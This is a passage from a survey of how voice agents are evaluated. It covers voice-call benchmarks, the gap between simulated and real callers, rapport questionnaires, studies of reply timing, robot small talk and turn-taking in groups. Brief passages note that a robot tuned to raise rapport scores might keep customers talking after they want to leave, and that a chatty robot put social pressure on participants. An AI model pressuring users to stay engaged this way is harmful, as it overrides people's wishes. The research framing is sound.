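*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the software company ServiceNow, scores the outcome of a call separately from the experience of being on the call. Its 213 scenarios cover airlines, human resources in healthcare, and IT support.

To pass on accuracy, an agent must complete the task, stay faithful to company policy and the facts, and pronounce details such as confirmation codes correctly. To pass on experience, it must take turns at suitable times, keep the conversation moving, and be brief enough for a listener to follow. A call must meet all three thresholds in a category to pass it, so an agent that gets a confirmation code wrong fails on accuracy however well it handles the conversation.

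None of the 12 systems passed more than half of its calls on both scores. The most balanced, GPT-Realtime-1.5, passed 47% on accuracy and 57% on experience. A cascade built around GPT-5.4 had the highest accuracy, 50%, but passed fewer than 1% of calls on experience. Cascades with strong language models typically took more than five seconds to answer when they had to query a database.

Each system attempted each scenario five times. GPT-Realtime-1.5 passed on accuracy at least once in 71% of scenarios, but its estimated chance of passing all five attempts was 28%. This estimate is the average of *p*⁵ across scenarios, where *p* is the pass rate for each scenario. An agent that handles a request correctly 80% of the time has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of doing so five times in a row. For a company that takes thousands of calls, consistency across attempts matters more than the best attempt.

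The name "experience" overstates what the second score measures, because no person experienced the calls. Language models rate brevity and progress, and their ratings match those of human annotators about as closely as the annotators' ratings match each other. But nearly all the difference between systems comes from turn-taking. The software computes that part from timestamps and fixed thresholds, so the score can show that an agent was slow but not whether a caller would have minded.

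### How much the caller should react

A simulated caller that adapts to each agent makes the conversation more natural, but it also makes comparisons between agents less fair because each agent has a different conversation. Other benchmarks handle this tradeoff in different ways.

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) uses an examiner that adapts to the agent it is testing. The examiner is OpenAI's voice model gpt-realtime, which works through a list of goals and moves on only when the agent has dealt with the current one. When it books a restaurant table, for example, it asks for a table, gives the party size, leaves a name and then asks for confirmation. A fast version of the examiner interrupts and gives backchannels, while a slow version waits.

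Moshi's score for keeping track of people and things rose from 2.76 out of 5 with the fast examiner to 3.84 with the slow one. GPT-Realtime's fell from 4.51 to 4.12, so a slower examiner doesn't help every agent. GPT-Realtime had the highest scores overall, but the examiner came from the same family of models, which may have favored it. The automated judge's turn-taking scores correlated with human scores at 0.61, which is too weak to rely on the judge for a single exchange.

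In *M3-DuplexBench*, Fukuda, Ando and colleagues (2026) play agents fixed recordings of users, which makes the agents easier to compare but means the user cannot adapt to them. The recordings cover casual chat and question-and-answer sessions in English and Japanese, with about an hour of test audio for each combination. The recorded user is answering someone else, so to find out whether this matters, the researchers test agents with no earlier conversation, with the agent's own earlier replies, and, where the model allows it, with the original partner's replies inserted as if the agent had spoken them. The history changed the timing of some models much more than others. The Japanese models were worse than the English ones at telling the end of a turn from a pause, but the language may not be the cause, since the models also differed.

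*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of real people, so the callers cannot react to the agent. Twelve people recorded 100 requests with natural hesitations and self-corrections, such as asking for a flight to New York and then changing it to Boston in the same request. The agent must use the right tools with the right details. GPT-Realtime did best, completing 60% of all requests and 59% of those with a self-correction, though it spoke too early in 13.5% of its turns. A cascade completed only 18% of the requests with a self-correction.

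*EchoChain* (Modi, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) falls between the two approaches. Language models write the user's lines during the conversation, but the software plays each interruption at a fixed delay after the agent starts to speak. The interruption adds new information, and the agent must revise its answer. Across 200 conversations, Grok Voice Agent passed 48.5%, GPT-Realtime 45%, Amazon's Nova Sonic 2 26.5% and Gemini Live 2.5 16.5%.

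Annotators sorted the failures into three main types. In *contextual inertia*, the agent acknowledges new information but doesn't use it. For example, it accepts a request to avoid caffeine and then recommends a caffeinated drink. In *interruption amnesia*, it stops doing something it had been doing correctly, such as giving times in two time zones. In *objective displacement*, it deals with the interruption but abandons the original request. A timing score wouldn't reflect any of these failures, because the agent may have stopped and resumed at the right moments.

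In a sample of 48 conversations, the four models failed 92 times when the user interrupted to give information and 55 times when the user waited until the end of the answer to give it. Interruptions seem to cause about 40% of the failures. The true share may be lower, because the benchmark includes only conversations in which an automated classifier had flagged a failure. Some of those failures would not recur on a second attempt, even with the interruption. This selection also makes the overall pass rates look worse.

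*Instruct-FD* tests whether an agent can change its timing on request, for example to jump in at a mistake when tutoring or to listen when counselling. It pairs the same scripted conversation with different instructions, giving 912 test cases across 29 scenarios. Gemini had the best overall score of the six systems, following the instruction in 64.4% of cases. When told to interrupt under certain conditions, such as a factual error or a danger, no system did so in more than 11.7% of cases.

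Each test also runs without the instruction, to show whether the instruction changes the agent's behavior. Fun-Audio-Chat listened silently in 91% of the cases that required it, but it was just as silent without the instruction. Gemini gave suitable backchannels in 50% of cases, 42.5 points more than without the instruction, but its interruptions didn't change. An agent that can't interrupt when instructed is poorly suited to intervening in a quarrel, even if it understands the situation well.

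### Comparing simulated callers with people

The largest comparison, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), used typed chat. In it, 451 people played the customer in 165 tasks from the written benchmark behind *τ-Voice*, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It scored higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

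The reason seems to be that simulated customers are easier to serve. People wrote very short messages in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o simulating customers. A real customer might begin by just asking for help with a return, while a simulated one often gives a full name, email address and order number in its first message. When something goes wrong, simulated customers are more likely than people to try another approach politely, and less likely to call the problem ridiculous.

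Zhou and colleagues score the similarity on each such measure as

100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

where *M* is the model's figure and *H* the human one. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of turns and people in 15.3%, which gives 48 out of 100. An overall index combines these scores with how well the simulator matches people's task results and their ratings of the agent. The best simulator reached 76.0, while separate groups of people, compared with each other, reached 92.7. Models built specially to imitate users did no better. A prompt that described the known differences brought some habits closer to people's but lowered the overall index of one simulator from 70.9 to 64.6.

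An agent's average success rate can be similar with simulated customers and with people even when its success on particular groups of tasks differs widely. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 typed shopping tasks that covered every level of difficulty for simulated customers, so the agent's average with them was 50% by design. With people in the United States, it was 45.2%. But on tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time, and on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time. Chance could explain part of the rise from 0% to 30.8%, since five failures in a row don't prove that a task is impossible, but it is a less likely explanation for the drop from 60% to 39.0%.

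The match was also worse for some groups. The typical error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group (39.4% against 50.6%). The choice of simulator also affected the agent's score, which rose from 67.0% to 75.9% when one Claude model replaced another as the customer.

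Seshadri and colleagues also examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 49% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24% of those with people, who more often misread the task or left something out. In *τ-Voice*, annotators blamed the agent for 79% of failures in one set of calls and 90% in another, which Ray and colleagues take as a sign that the benchmark measures the agent. These figures do show that the simulated caller seldom causes a call to fail, but real callers make more mistakes, and a good agent would have to cope with them.

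In speech, simulated callers can differ from people in ways that typed chat can't show. Wang, Khasanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prompts versus Rules*, found that written instructions don't reliably make a simulated caller hesitate, interrupt and give backchannels as people do. When they gave GPT-4o mini the *τ-Voice* caller's instructions on hesitation, 72% of its "um"s and "uh"s came at the first word of a turn, whereas people also hesitate mid-sentence while they search for a word.

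Wang and colleagues at Dialpad, which sells voice products, propose a replacement that uses fixed rules. The simulated caller can interrupt when the agent pauses for 200 ms, provided the agent has said at least 12 words, is not asking a question, and has been talking for at least 10 − 8.5*b* seconds, where *b* is a setting above 0 and up to 1. The minimum talking time is therefore 1.5 seconds when *b* is 1 and 8.3 seconds when it is 0.2. This makes the caller's behaviour easy to control, but they point out that it doesn't necessarily make the behaviour realistic.

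Another approach is to train a simulated caller on speech. *SpokenUS* (2026) was trained on 52,390 dialogues that include interruptions, hesitations and emotional tones of voice, and listeners gave it an average naturalness rating of 4.06. A caller that sounds natural may still make unnatural choices. Seven reviewers passed all 50 of the *EVA-Bench* conversations they checked for realism, but they were asked whether a real user might plausibly say such things. That test wouldn't detect a lack of variety, such as callers who are all polite.

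The typed studies suggest that simulation usually makes agents look better than they are. In voice, it could make them look better or worse, because a simulated caller that volunteers every detail makes the agent's job easier, while one that interrupts can make it harder. Both typed comparisons also had people talk to only one agent, so they cannot show whether people would rank several agents in the same order as simulated callers do, which matters more than the exact scores when choosing between agents.

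### What simulation gains and loses

The clearest advantage of simulated callers is scale. The main *EVA-Bench* results required 12,780 calls. At five minutes each, those calls would take human callers more than 1,000 hours, and a developer may want to repeat them after every change to the agent. Simulation also gives developers control over timing and background noise. A simulated caller can interrupt four agents at the same point in their answers, or make the same call with and without a barking dog, which a human caller could not do.

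Simulated callers still need to be checked. Bogavelli and colleagues used software to check each call before scoring it. The software rejected and reran 12% of the calls, nearly always because the simulated caller had not followed its instructions.

Simulated callers lack a real caller's stake in the call. The *τ-Voice* caller has a perfect memory and, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge, more patience than real users. Its calls can last 20 minutes. The examiner in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* repeats or rephrases its request until the agent deals with it. A person might get bored, start reading email or hang up. The *τ-Voice* caller also reads the agent's words from a transcript instead of listening, so a bored or sarcastic tone has no effect on it.

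Developers could program a simulated caller to act annoyed, for example by hanging up after the third interruption. But that limit would be their guess about what people tolerate, and an agent that did well would only have met that guess. Someone has to observe real callers before the limit can be set properly.

Zhou and colleagues reasonably suggest that developers use simulated callers to compare many agents, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. The developers would report whether the ranking holds.

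### Why task success is weak evidence of rapport

A database can show that a refund went through, but not whether the caller felt heard. Voice agents can complete tasks without coordinating well with callers. In *τ-Voice*, Grok completed the most tasks but interrupted callers 84 times per 100 turns. In *EVA-Bench*, the most accurate system almost never met the benchmark's standard for experience. Coordination is the part of rapport that these benchmarks come closest to measuring.

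Zhou and colleagues have the most direct evidence, because their participants rated the agent after each chat. Participants considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark had marked as failures, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those marked as passes. They rated the agent's efficiency, its humanlikeness and the overall conversation nearly the same in both groups of conversations.

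Customers may still care about results. The benchmark measures success crudely, since it fails an agent that solves the problem in an unexpected way and gives a completed task and a correct refusal the same mark. A better measure might predict the ratings more closely. Some failures must damage rapport, such as asking a caller to spell the same name four times.

Simulated callers' ratings are not a reliable substitute for people's. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the participants, it overestimated how humanlike the agent seemed by about 55% of the scale and gave much higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again. Only its ratings of task success were slightly lower than the participants'.

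## Rapport rated in live conversation

To measure rapport with an agent, researchers need people who have talked with it or watched someone else do so. They ask participants about the conversation afterwards, have observers rate a recording, or track what participants do, such as staying, laughing, sharing something personal or coming back another day.

How a conversation looks on video can conflict with what the participant says about it. *See You Later, Alligator* (Pineda, Brown and Huang, 2025) describes a participant who chatted with a robot arm for ten more turns when their shared task was almost over. This looks like rapport on video, but the participant said afterwards that the robot "just kept asking questions" and that stopping it felt bad.

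### The Connection-Coordination Rapport scale

Most rapport questionnaires ask participants about their own experience. In *Connection-Coordination Rapport (CCR) Scale*, Lin, Dinner and colleagues (2025) wanted a questionnaire that observers could fill in too. They define rapport as "a feeling of mutual understanding and interpersonal connection" that develops through interaction. They took terms from ten dictionaries, 40 research papers and the answers of 51 members of the public, then reduced 67 candidate items to 27 words and short phrases.

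Next, 288 people each watched one of four short videos of a person with a robot. In one, the robot played ping-pong, and in another it insulted and fought the person. Viewers rated how strongly they agreed that each quality was present, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Lin and colleagues then ran a factor analysis, which finds groups of items that people tend to rate alike. It produced two groups, which they named Connection and Coordination. They kept only items with a strong link to one group (at least 0.6) and a weak link to the other (at most 0.3).

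The final scale has 18 items. The University of Chicago's *Full-Length 18-Item CCR Scale* also gives a shorter form with eight.

| Factor | Items in the full scale | Items in the short form |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | Closeness, connection, empathy, enthusiasm, excitement, friendliness, getting along, liking each other, positivity, respect, sympathy, warmth | Connection, getting along, empathy, respect |
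| Coordination | Coordination, focus, attentiveness, smooth flow, equal participation, engagement | Coordination, engagement, smooth flow, attentiveness |

The rapport score is the average of the two factor scores, so the six Coordination items count for as much as the twelve Connection items. A smooth but cold robot that averages 2 for Connection and 4 for Coordination scores 3.0, whereas a plain average of all 18 items would give it 2.67.

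The scale omits "understanding", although Lin and colleagues' definition of rapport begins with it. Viewers linked the word to both groups (0.58 and 0.35), so the rule excluded it, along with "trust" and "harmony". "Empathy" may cover some of the same ground. The HRI Scale Database grades questionnaires used in robot research, and its entry *Connection-Coordination Rapport Scale* (2025) nevertheless gives the scale 100%, including a tick for capturing its own definition. That grade mostly reflects how carefully the developers built the scale, and a well-built scale can still fail to predict what people do.

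The two factors also differ from the three components that Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal proposed, because one factor combines attention and coordination. The scale therefore could not properly describe their example of pedestrians, who coordinate without paying attention. Attention and coordination may have merged partly because the clips lasted less than a minute, which gave viewers little chance to see a robot that pays attention but responds at the wrong times.

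In a second study, 201 people rated four new videos and ranked them by rapport. The CCR scores put the videos in the same order as the average ranking. A robot dog that never speaks came first in both. An older questionnaire, designed for animated agents, also produced this order, and its scores correlated with the CCR scores at 0.84. The CCR scale predicted individual rankings only slightly better than the older questionnaire did. Its main advantages are practical, since its items are short, apply to many kinds of robot, and need no rewording for observers.

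### A live test of the scale

The third study tested the scale in person. At a museum in Chicago, 44 visitors told a small robot about a personal problem in three separate messages. For half of them, the robot nodded after each message and said a sympathetic sentence about the problem. For the others, it sat still and told them to go on to the next part. A hidden operator controlled both versions. The table gives average scores on scales from 1 to 5. Participants gave the first three ratings, and coders who watched the videos gave the last two.

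| Measure | Responsive robot | Unresponsive robot |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rapport | 3.44 | 2.37 |
| Connection | 3.36 | 1.95 |
| Coordination | 3.52 | 2.80 |
| Leaning in, smiling and eye contact | 3.57 | 2.14 |
| Length and depth of self-disclosure | 3.21 | 2.82 |

People who reported more rapport also leaned in and smiled more, but the difference in self-disclosure was small enough that it could be due to chance. This may be because the instructions required both groups to describe a problem, which left less room for them to differ. The sample was also too small to exclude a substantial effect.

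A low Coordination score does not by itself show that an agent's timing was bad. Participants ended each message by saying "and that's it", which told the operator to reply, so neither robot had to detect the end of a turn. Lin and colleagues suggest that Coordination fell less than Connection because both robots replied promptly, but it still fell by 0.72 points. The Coordination factor includes a rating for attentiveness, which nodding can reasonably raise.

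### When participants and observers disagree

*Validation of a Multi-level Self-Report Rapport Scale* (Reverdy, Silem and Cassell, 2026) points out that earlier studies often found that participants and observers rated the same conversation differently. The behaviours that predicted participants' ratings also differed from those that predicted observers' ratings. Observers can't see boredom behind a polite smile, and they may mistake shyness for dislike.

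Self-reports can still be inaccurate. Reverdy and colleagues cite work suggesting that people partly infer their feelings from how they behaved, and that the beginning and end of an interaction have too much influence on a rating given afterwards. An agent that talks well for nine minutes but handles the goodbye badly could get a worse rating than it deserves.

Even two people in the same conversation may disagree about their rapport. Reverdy and colleagues asked 30 groups of four French speakers who had not met before to plan festivals and a trip to Paris. Each person then rated their rapport with each of the other three. Across the 180 pairs, one person's rating of a partner hardly predicted the partner's rating in return (the correlation was 0.11, which could be chance). One reason may be that nearly everyone gave high ratings, averaging about 5.7 out of 7, which leaves little variation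 to correlate. About a quarter of the variation was between groups, so ratings from the same group are not independent.

Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal argued that rapport is a property of the pair. If they are right, a single questionnaire captures only one partner's impression of it. With a voice agent, only the user's impression is available.

Automatic measures of behaviour don't settle such disagreements either. In 16 of the groups, Reverdy and colleagues measured how closely people's vocal pitch moved together. Pairs whose pitch matched more closely reported less rapport, though matching might seem a good sign of being in step. For an agent meant to put users at ease, the users' own reports should therefore come first, with observers' ratings and behavioural measures used to check whether politeness or poor memory has distorted them.

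### Quick replies and long silences

In 2022, Emma Templeton and colleagues at Dartmouth College published three studies of the link between quick replies and feelings of connection. In the first, according to Dartmouth's *When two people are on the same page in a conversation*, 66 people each had ten conversations with different strangers, on any topic. People felt more connected and enjoyed the conversation more when replies were faster, and their partner's speed mattered more than their own. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, explains that people take a quick reply as a sign of interest.

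Since people who get on may reply faster, the researchers also played conversation clips to outside listeners. Technology Networks' *Researchers Can Tell Whether You've Clicked With Someone in Conversation* reports that the clips were identical except for the reply times. Ellwood's *How fast you respond to someone during conversation* (2022) reports that listeners judged the people in the versions with faster replies to be more connected, although nobody had told them to pay attention to timing.

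So timing alone changes how a conversation sounds to an outsider. It is less certain whether timing changes what the speakers feel, because testing this would require an experiment that delays one person's replies during a live conversation. The results may also not extend to voice agents, because many agents' replies are slower than most of those Templeton's team studied. Ellwood adds that arguments and negotiations remain untested, and in a quarrel a fast reply may only mean that someone has stopped listening.

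*Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends* (2023), also from Templeton's team, examined gaps of more than two seconds. Between strangers, these gaps marked moments of disconnection, and independent raters found them awkward. Friends had more of them and felt more connected during them. Scimex's *Silence may be awkward when talking to a stranger* reports that friends' gaps also contained more genuine laughter and were less likely to come before a change of topic.

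These results seem to conflict with Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal's proposal that awkward silences matter more as people get to know each other, but they may not, because a silence in which two friends are laughing or thinking is not awkward. A test that records only the length of a gap would score a silence between friends the same as one between strangers. It is also unclear whether an agent that has talked with someone every day for a year should be judged by the standard for friends or the one for strangers. Users might accept its silences as they would a friend's, or assume that the connection had dropped.

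### Robots that make small talk

Pineda, Brown and Huang tested small talk with an industrial robot arm that has no face. Each of 58 people built a structure from plastic pipes and asked the robot for the pieces they needed. With half of them, the robot only confirmed these requests, while with the others it also used GPT-4o to chat about a topic they had said they liked.

People rated their rapport with the chatty robot higher on a four-item questionnaire. The difference, calculated from the published statistics, is about 2.5 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. All 29 people with the chatty robot answered its small talk, 21 of them at the first attempt, and 17 asked it questions. More than half kept talking after requesting their last pipe, though Pineda and colleagues give the number as 17 in one place and 19 in another.

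The higher rapport brought few other measurable benefits. People with the chatty robot were not significantly less bored, and were no more willing to work with it again. They also took longer to finish because they spent more time idle. One participant kept chatting because this might be the last chance to talk to a robot, so novelty may explain some of the chatting.

Politeness probably explains some of it too, as it did for the participant who felt bad about stopping the robot. Another participant said the robot "would just keep shooting questions". An agent can therefore get high rapport ratings while putting unwanted social pressure on people, which is one of several ways a likeable agent can do harm.

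The experiment shows that some small talk produces more rapport than none, but it did not test the timing of that talk. The robot was very slow to reply because it processed speech in chunks of 2.6 seconds and treated a remark as finished only after a completely silent chunk. Every answer to small talk came after a gap that would have been awkward between human strangers. People may expect less of a robot arm, and a screen and a chime indicated when it was processing. Warm content can evidently get high ratings despite long delays, at least in a first meeting.

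The sample also leaves out some of the people for whom the robot would have worked least well. Pineda and colleagues excluded 12 of their 70 recruits, five of them because the speech recogniser handled their accents poorly.

A follow-up experiment, *From Small Talk to Rapport* (Pineda, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), varied how much the robot said about itself. Between people, sharing something personal usually encourages the other person to do the same. In the experiment, 50 people sorted pipe fittings beside the same model of arm for about 17 minutes. One version of the robot was reserved, disclosing something about itself in 17% of its remarks. The other did so in 46%, describing invented experiences that included past conversations with other people.

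People volunteered fewer personal remarks to the more open robot, although the two groups seem to have disclosed about equally right after the robot prompted them. The more open robot also scored 0.86 points lower for Coordination on the CCR scale, after adjustment for participant characteristics such as age and experience with robots. The average effect on Connection was not significant.

Privacy is one plausible explanation. A participant who heard the robot repeat what others had supposedly told it concluded that it would repeat their words too, and stopped sharing. Other participants found a robot arm's personal stories insincere. People who had already worked in teams with robots reacted worse to the open version.

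Delay could also have contributed to the lower Coordination score. The open robot ran an extra language-model step to rewrite its replies, which may have slowed it down, and it used about 22% more words. Some caution about the size of the effect is also sensible, because the researchers let software choose which participant characteristics to adjust for based on how well they improved the fit, which tends to make results look firmer than they are.

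Both robot-arm experiments lasted a single session, and Lin and colleagues have validated the CCR scale only for short encounters. Regular users of AI companions need a different questionnaire. Banks (2025) developed one in *Measuring Machine Companionship* with 467 people who used text-based AI for social purposes, then checked it with another 249. Its items refer to "my connection with" a named companion, so they cover the whole relationship rather than one conversation.

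### GPT-Live against its predecessor

OpenAI tested GPT-Live against Advanced Voice Mode in pairs of matched conversations, each lasting 5 to 10 minutes. People compared the two systems on turn-taking, interruptions, flow, naturalness and overall preference. OpenAI reports that they "strongly preferred" both GPT-Live-1 and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini to Advanced Voice Mode. Conversations of this length are a real improvement on short clips because people have time to become irritated by an agent's habits.

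However, OpenAI does not state in the text of the announcement how many people took part, who they were, how large the majority was, or whether they held the conversations themselves or listened to recordings. The sample size matters because if 21 out of 30 people prefer a system, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 83%, whereas if 210 out of 300 do, it is probably between 65% and 75%.

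It is also uncertain why people preferred GPT-Live. It can pass difficult questions to a stronger model, and OpenAI remastered its voices for the launch, so people may have liked its answers or its sound as much as its timing. A preference also only ranks the two systems, and someone can strongly prefer the new version yet feel no rapport with it. CCR ratings of both systems would have separated warmth from coordination and let other developers compare their own agents.

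### A robot in a drugstore

*Multimodal Rapport Estimation in Real-World HRI* (Sakuramoto, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of a 30 cm tall robot that greeted customers, gave directions and chatted in a Japanese drugstore for 32 hours over six days. Unlike laboratory participants, who have agreed to talk to a robot, these customers could walk away. A hidden operator spoke through a voice changer and controlled the robot's gestures and gaze, so any rapport partly reflects the operator's social skill.

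The researchers kept 62 of the 131 sessions recorded with the robot in the store. They excluded groups of four or more, sessions with a preschool child, and sessions in which customers spoke no more than once. The remaining sessions lasted 54 seconds on average. These exclusions make rating easier, but the last one removes many sessions in which the robot failed to engage anyone. The average rapport score of 3.72 out of 5 therefore applies to customers who were willing to interact with the robot.

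Three trained observers watched the videos and rated each customer's apparent rapport with the robot on a Japanese translation of the eight-item CCR scale. The customers were not asked for their own ratings. The observers gave low scores to customers who walked off while the robot was talking and high scores to those who asked questions and laughed.

The average of the three observers' ratings had good reliability, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.85, where 1 means perfect agreement. A single observer's reliability would be about 0.65 by the standard conversion formula, so a developer who hires only one rater can expect much noisier scores.

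Sakuramoto and colleagues then tested whether AI models could estimate the ratings for 97 customers. A model could rank customers perfectly and still rate everyone half a point too high, an error that an ordinary correlation would not reveal. The researchers therefore used the concordance correlation coefficient:

ρ = 2*r* *s*₁ *s*₂ / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + (*m*₁ − *m*₂)²)

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's ratings and the observers', *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of ratings, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their averages. Suppose the correlation is 0.8, both standard deviations are 0.8, and the model rates everyone 0.5 points too high. The top of the fraction is 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 1.024, and the bottom is 0.64 + 0.64 + 0.25, or 1.53. The concordance is therefore about 0.67, compared with 0.8 if the model didn't have the constant error.

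| Model | Input | Average error | Correlation | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Transcript | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | Transcript | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Transcript | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Transcript and audio | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Transcript, audio and video | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Gemini plus two specialised models | Transcript, audio and video | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

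The average errors are less impressive than a comparison with random guessing suggests. Random guesses were off by 0.90 points, but giving every customer the same score of 3.72 would be off by only about 0.64, assuming the ratings roughly follow a bell curve. The language models that read only transcripts at best matched this constant guess. They did detect differences between customers, since their concordance was above zero, the score a constant guess would get.

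Gemini estimated Connection from the transcript better than Coordination (a concordance of 0.61 against 0.47). This makes sense because a transcript preserves friendly words but loses most of the timing. Adding sound lowered Gemini's correlation with the observers' ratings, another sign that a model with access to audio may not use it well.

The best result came from averaging Gemini's estimate from the transcript with those of two smaller models, one for sound and one for video. This average correlated with the three observers' average rating at 0.72, close to the 0.75 or so expected of a fourth observer if the three are typical. The 0.72 is probably slightly high, because the researchers chose the combination after examining results for the same 97 customers. The models learned to predict how rapport looks to observers, so a developer who trained a robot to raise this score might get one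 that makes customers laugh and keeps them talking even when they want to leave.

### Voice agents as job interviewers

A much larger field experiment relied on behaviour and applicants' own ratings. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied about 70,000 people applying for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions.

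Applicants interviewed by the agent received 12% more job offers than those interviewed by people. They were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to be in it a month later. Both groups rated their interviews about equally well. Among applicants who could choose, 78% chose the agent.

Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the agent improved hiring, but the link to rapport is weak. The agent's interviews drew out more job-relevant information, which would help recruiters choose suitable people even if the conversations felt cold. Staying in a job for a month depends far more on the pay, the manager and the work than on the interviewer's warmth. Many applicants may have chosen the agent because it was convenient or because they expected it to judge them less. The applicants' ratings are the closest measure of rapport, and the agent did about as well as the recruiters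 on them. To find out whether rapport affected who was hired, the researchers would have had to vary the agent's manner while keeping its questions the same.

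## When an agent should speak in a group

In a group, a voice agent cannot assume that every remark is meant for it or that it should speak whenever someone finishes, as it can when interviewing one applicant. Suppose Priya, Tom and Lena are planning a weekend trip while an agent listens, and Tom says, "We could do the museum on Monday." The agent has read that the museum is closed on Mondays. Detecting that Tom has finished is not enough for it to decide whether to speak. It also has to judge whether Tom was asking someone in particular, whether the group needs this fact now, and whether Lena, who knows the museum, is about to mention it herself.

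### Working out whose turn it is

Under the turn-taking rules of Sacks and colleagues, a speaker can pick who talks next or leave the turn open to anyone. In the typed group chats that Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used in *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts*, 95% of messages were addressed to everyone, leaving the next turn open. They gave GPT-4o the last five messages and asked who would write next. It was right 69.7% of the time when a message was addressed to one person, but only 12.1% of the time when the turn was open, about the same as random guessing.

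When "anyone" became a possible answer, a version of GPT-3.5 with extra training on such chats was right 81.0% of the time, up from 26.5%. Even this old model could usually recognise when anyone could speak next, although it couldn't predict who would. Mori, Inoue and colleagues found in *Analysing Next Speaker Prediction in Multi-Party Conversation Using Multimodal Large Language Models* that models name one person too often when several could reasonably speak, and that explaining the turn-taking rules to them reduces this bias.

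People find it hard to predict who will speak next even in face-to-face meetings, where they can also use gaze. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction*, Fukuda, Kano and colleagues (2026) showed 12 people recordings of four-person meetings from AMI, a widely used research collection. The recording stopped after each utterance, and the viewers said who was being addressed and who would speak next. They identified the addressee correctly 66.6% of the time, compared with 61.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Qwen3-14B predicted the next speaker better than the viewers did, even though it only read the transcript and they could see and hear the meeting. The viewers were not native English speakers, which may have lowered their accuracy.

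Gemini made little use of the video when predicting who would speak next. On a 100-point measure, it scored 57.7 with audio and video and 64.8 with neither. Adding a written label for what the speaker was looking at raised the 57.7 to 62.6, so gaze is evidently useful, but the model wasn't extracting it from the video.

An agent that can predict who will speak next must still decide whether to speak itself. It might correctly predict that Lena will go next without knowing whether she will mention the museum's opening hours or suggest lunch.

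### Why people speak or hold back

To learn how people decide whether to speak in a group, Liu and colleagues put 24 people in groups of three for short typed chats. Afterwards, the participants went through each transcript and explained why they had said something or kept it to themselves. They mentioned relevance most often (77 times), followed by gaps in what the group knew and the balance of who was talking (33 each). Urgency came up only 14 times. People also held back when someone else seemed about to contribute or had already made the point.

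Liu and colleagues built these reasons into a system called Inner Thoughts. After each message, or after ten seconds of silence, a language model writes several things the agent could say. It gives reasons for and against saying each one, then rates the agent's motivation from 1 to 5. The score is

1.02ᵏ × Σ *p*(*s*) × *s*

where *p*(*s*) is the probability that the model assigns to rating *s*, and *k* is the number of steps since the agent last spoke. If the model gives a 60% chance to a rating of 4, 30% to 3 and 10% to 5, the sum is 3.8. After ten silent steps, the score rises to about 4.6. The agent takes an open turn if its best thought passes a threshold, and a separate threshold controls whether it interrupts when the turn belongs to someone else.

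In about 82% of comparisons, people preferred this system to one that predicts the next speaker. But the multiplier suits a companion that is supposed to take an equal part in the chat better than an assistant that should mostly stay out of it. After 35 silent steps, it doubles a thought's score, so a thought rated 2 counts as a 4. By the system's definitions, a 2 is worth saying only in a long silence, while a 4 means the agent should speak as soon as the current speaker finishes.

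### Answer keys from scripts and transcripts

A preference for one system over another doesn't show whether a particular remark came at the right time. To judge that, researchers need a reference for when the agent should speak, which they can make in several ways.

*DiscussLLM* (Patel, Melvin and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3 to write group discussions based on questions from Yahoo Answers. In each, an assistant called Nexus speaks once, and silence is correct at every other turn. In one discussion, people wonder why the American emergency number is 911, and someone credits the radio operators of the *Titanic*. Nexus explains that the number was easy to remember and dial, but never says that the *Titanic* story is wrong. The answer key still labels this a factual correction.

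*DiscussLLM* measures timing mainly by "interruption accuracy", which is how often the model stays silent when it should. The best model scored 96.6%. A model that never spoke would score 100%, so evaluations also need a measure of how often the model misses a chance to speak.

*When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of error. Its dataset has about 217,000 examples from 16,000 conversations. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the conversations and the assistant's decisions to speak or stay silent. The table shows how training changed the behaviour of one model, Llama 3.1 8B.

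| Version of the model | Spoke when it should have been silent | Silent when it should have spoken |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 73.1% | 12.8% |
| Trained on labelled examples | 4.4% | 52.1% |
| Then trained with rewards and penalties | 22.7% | 18.6% |

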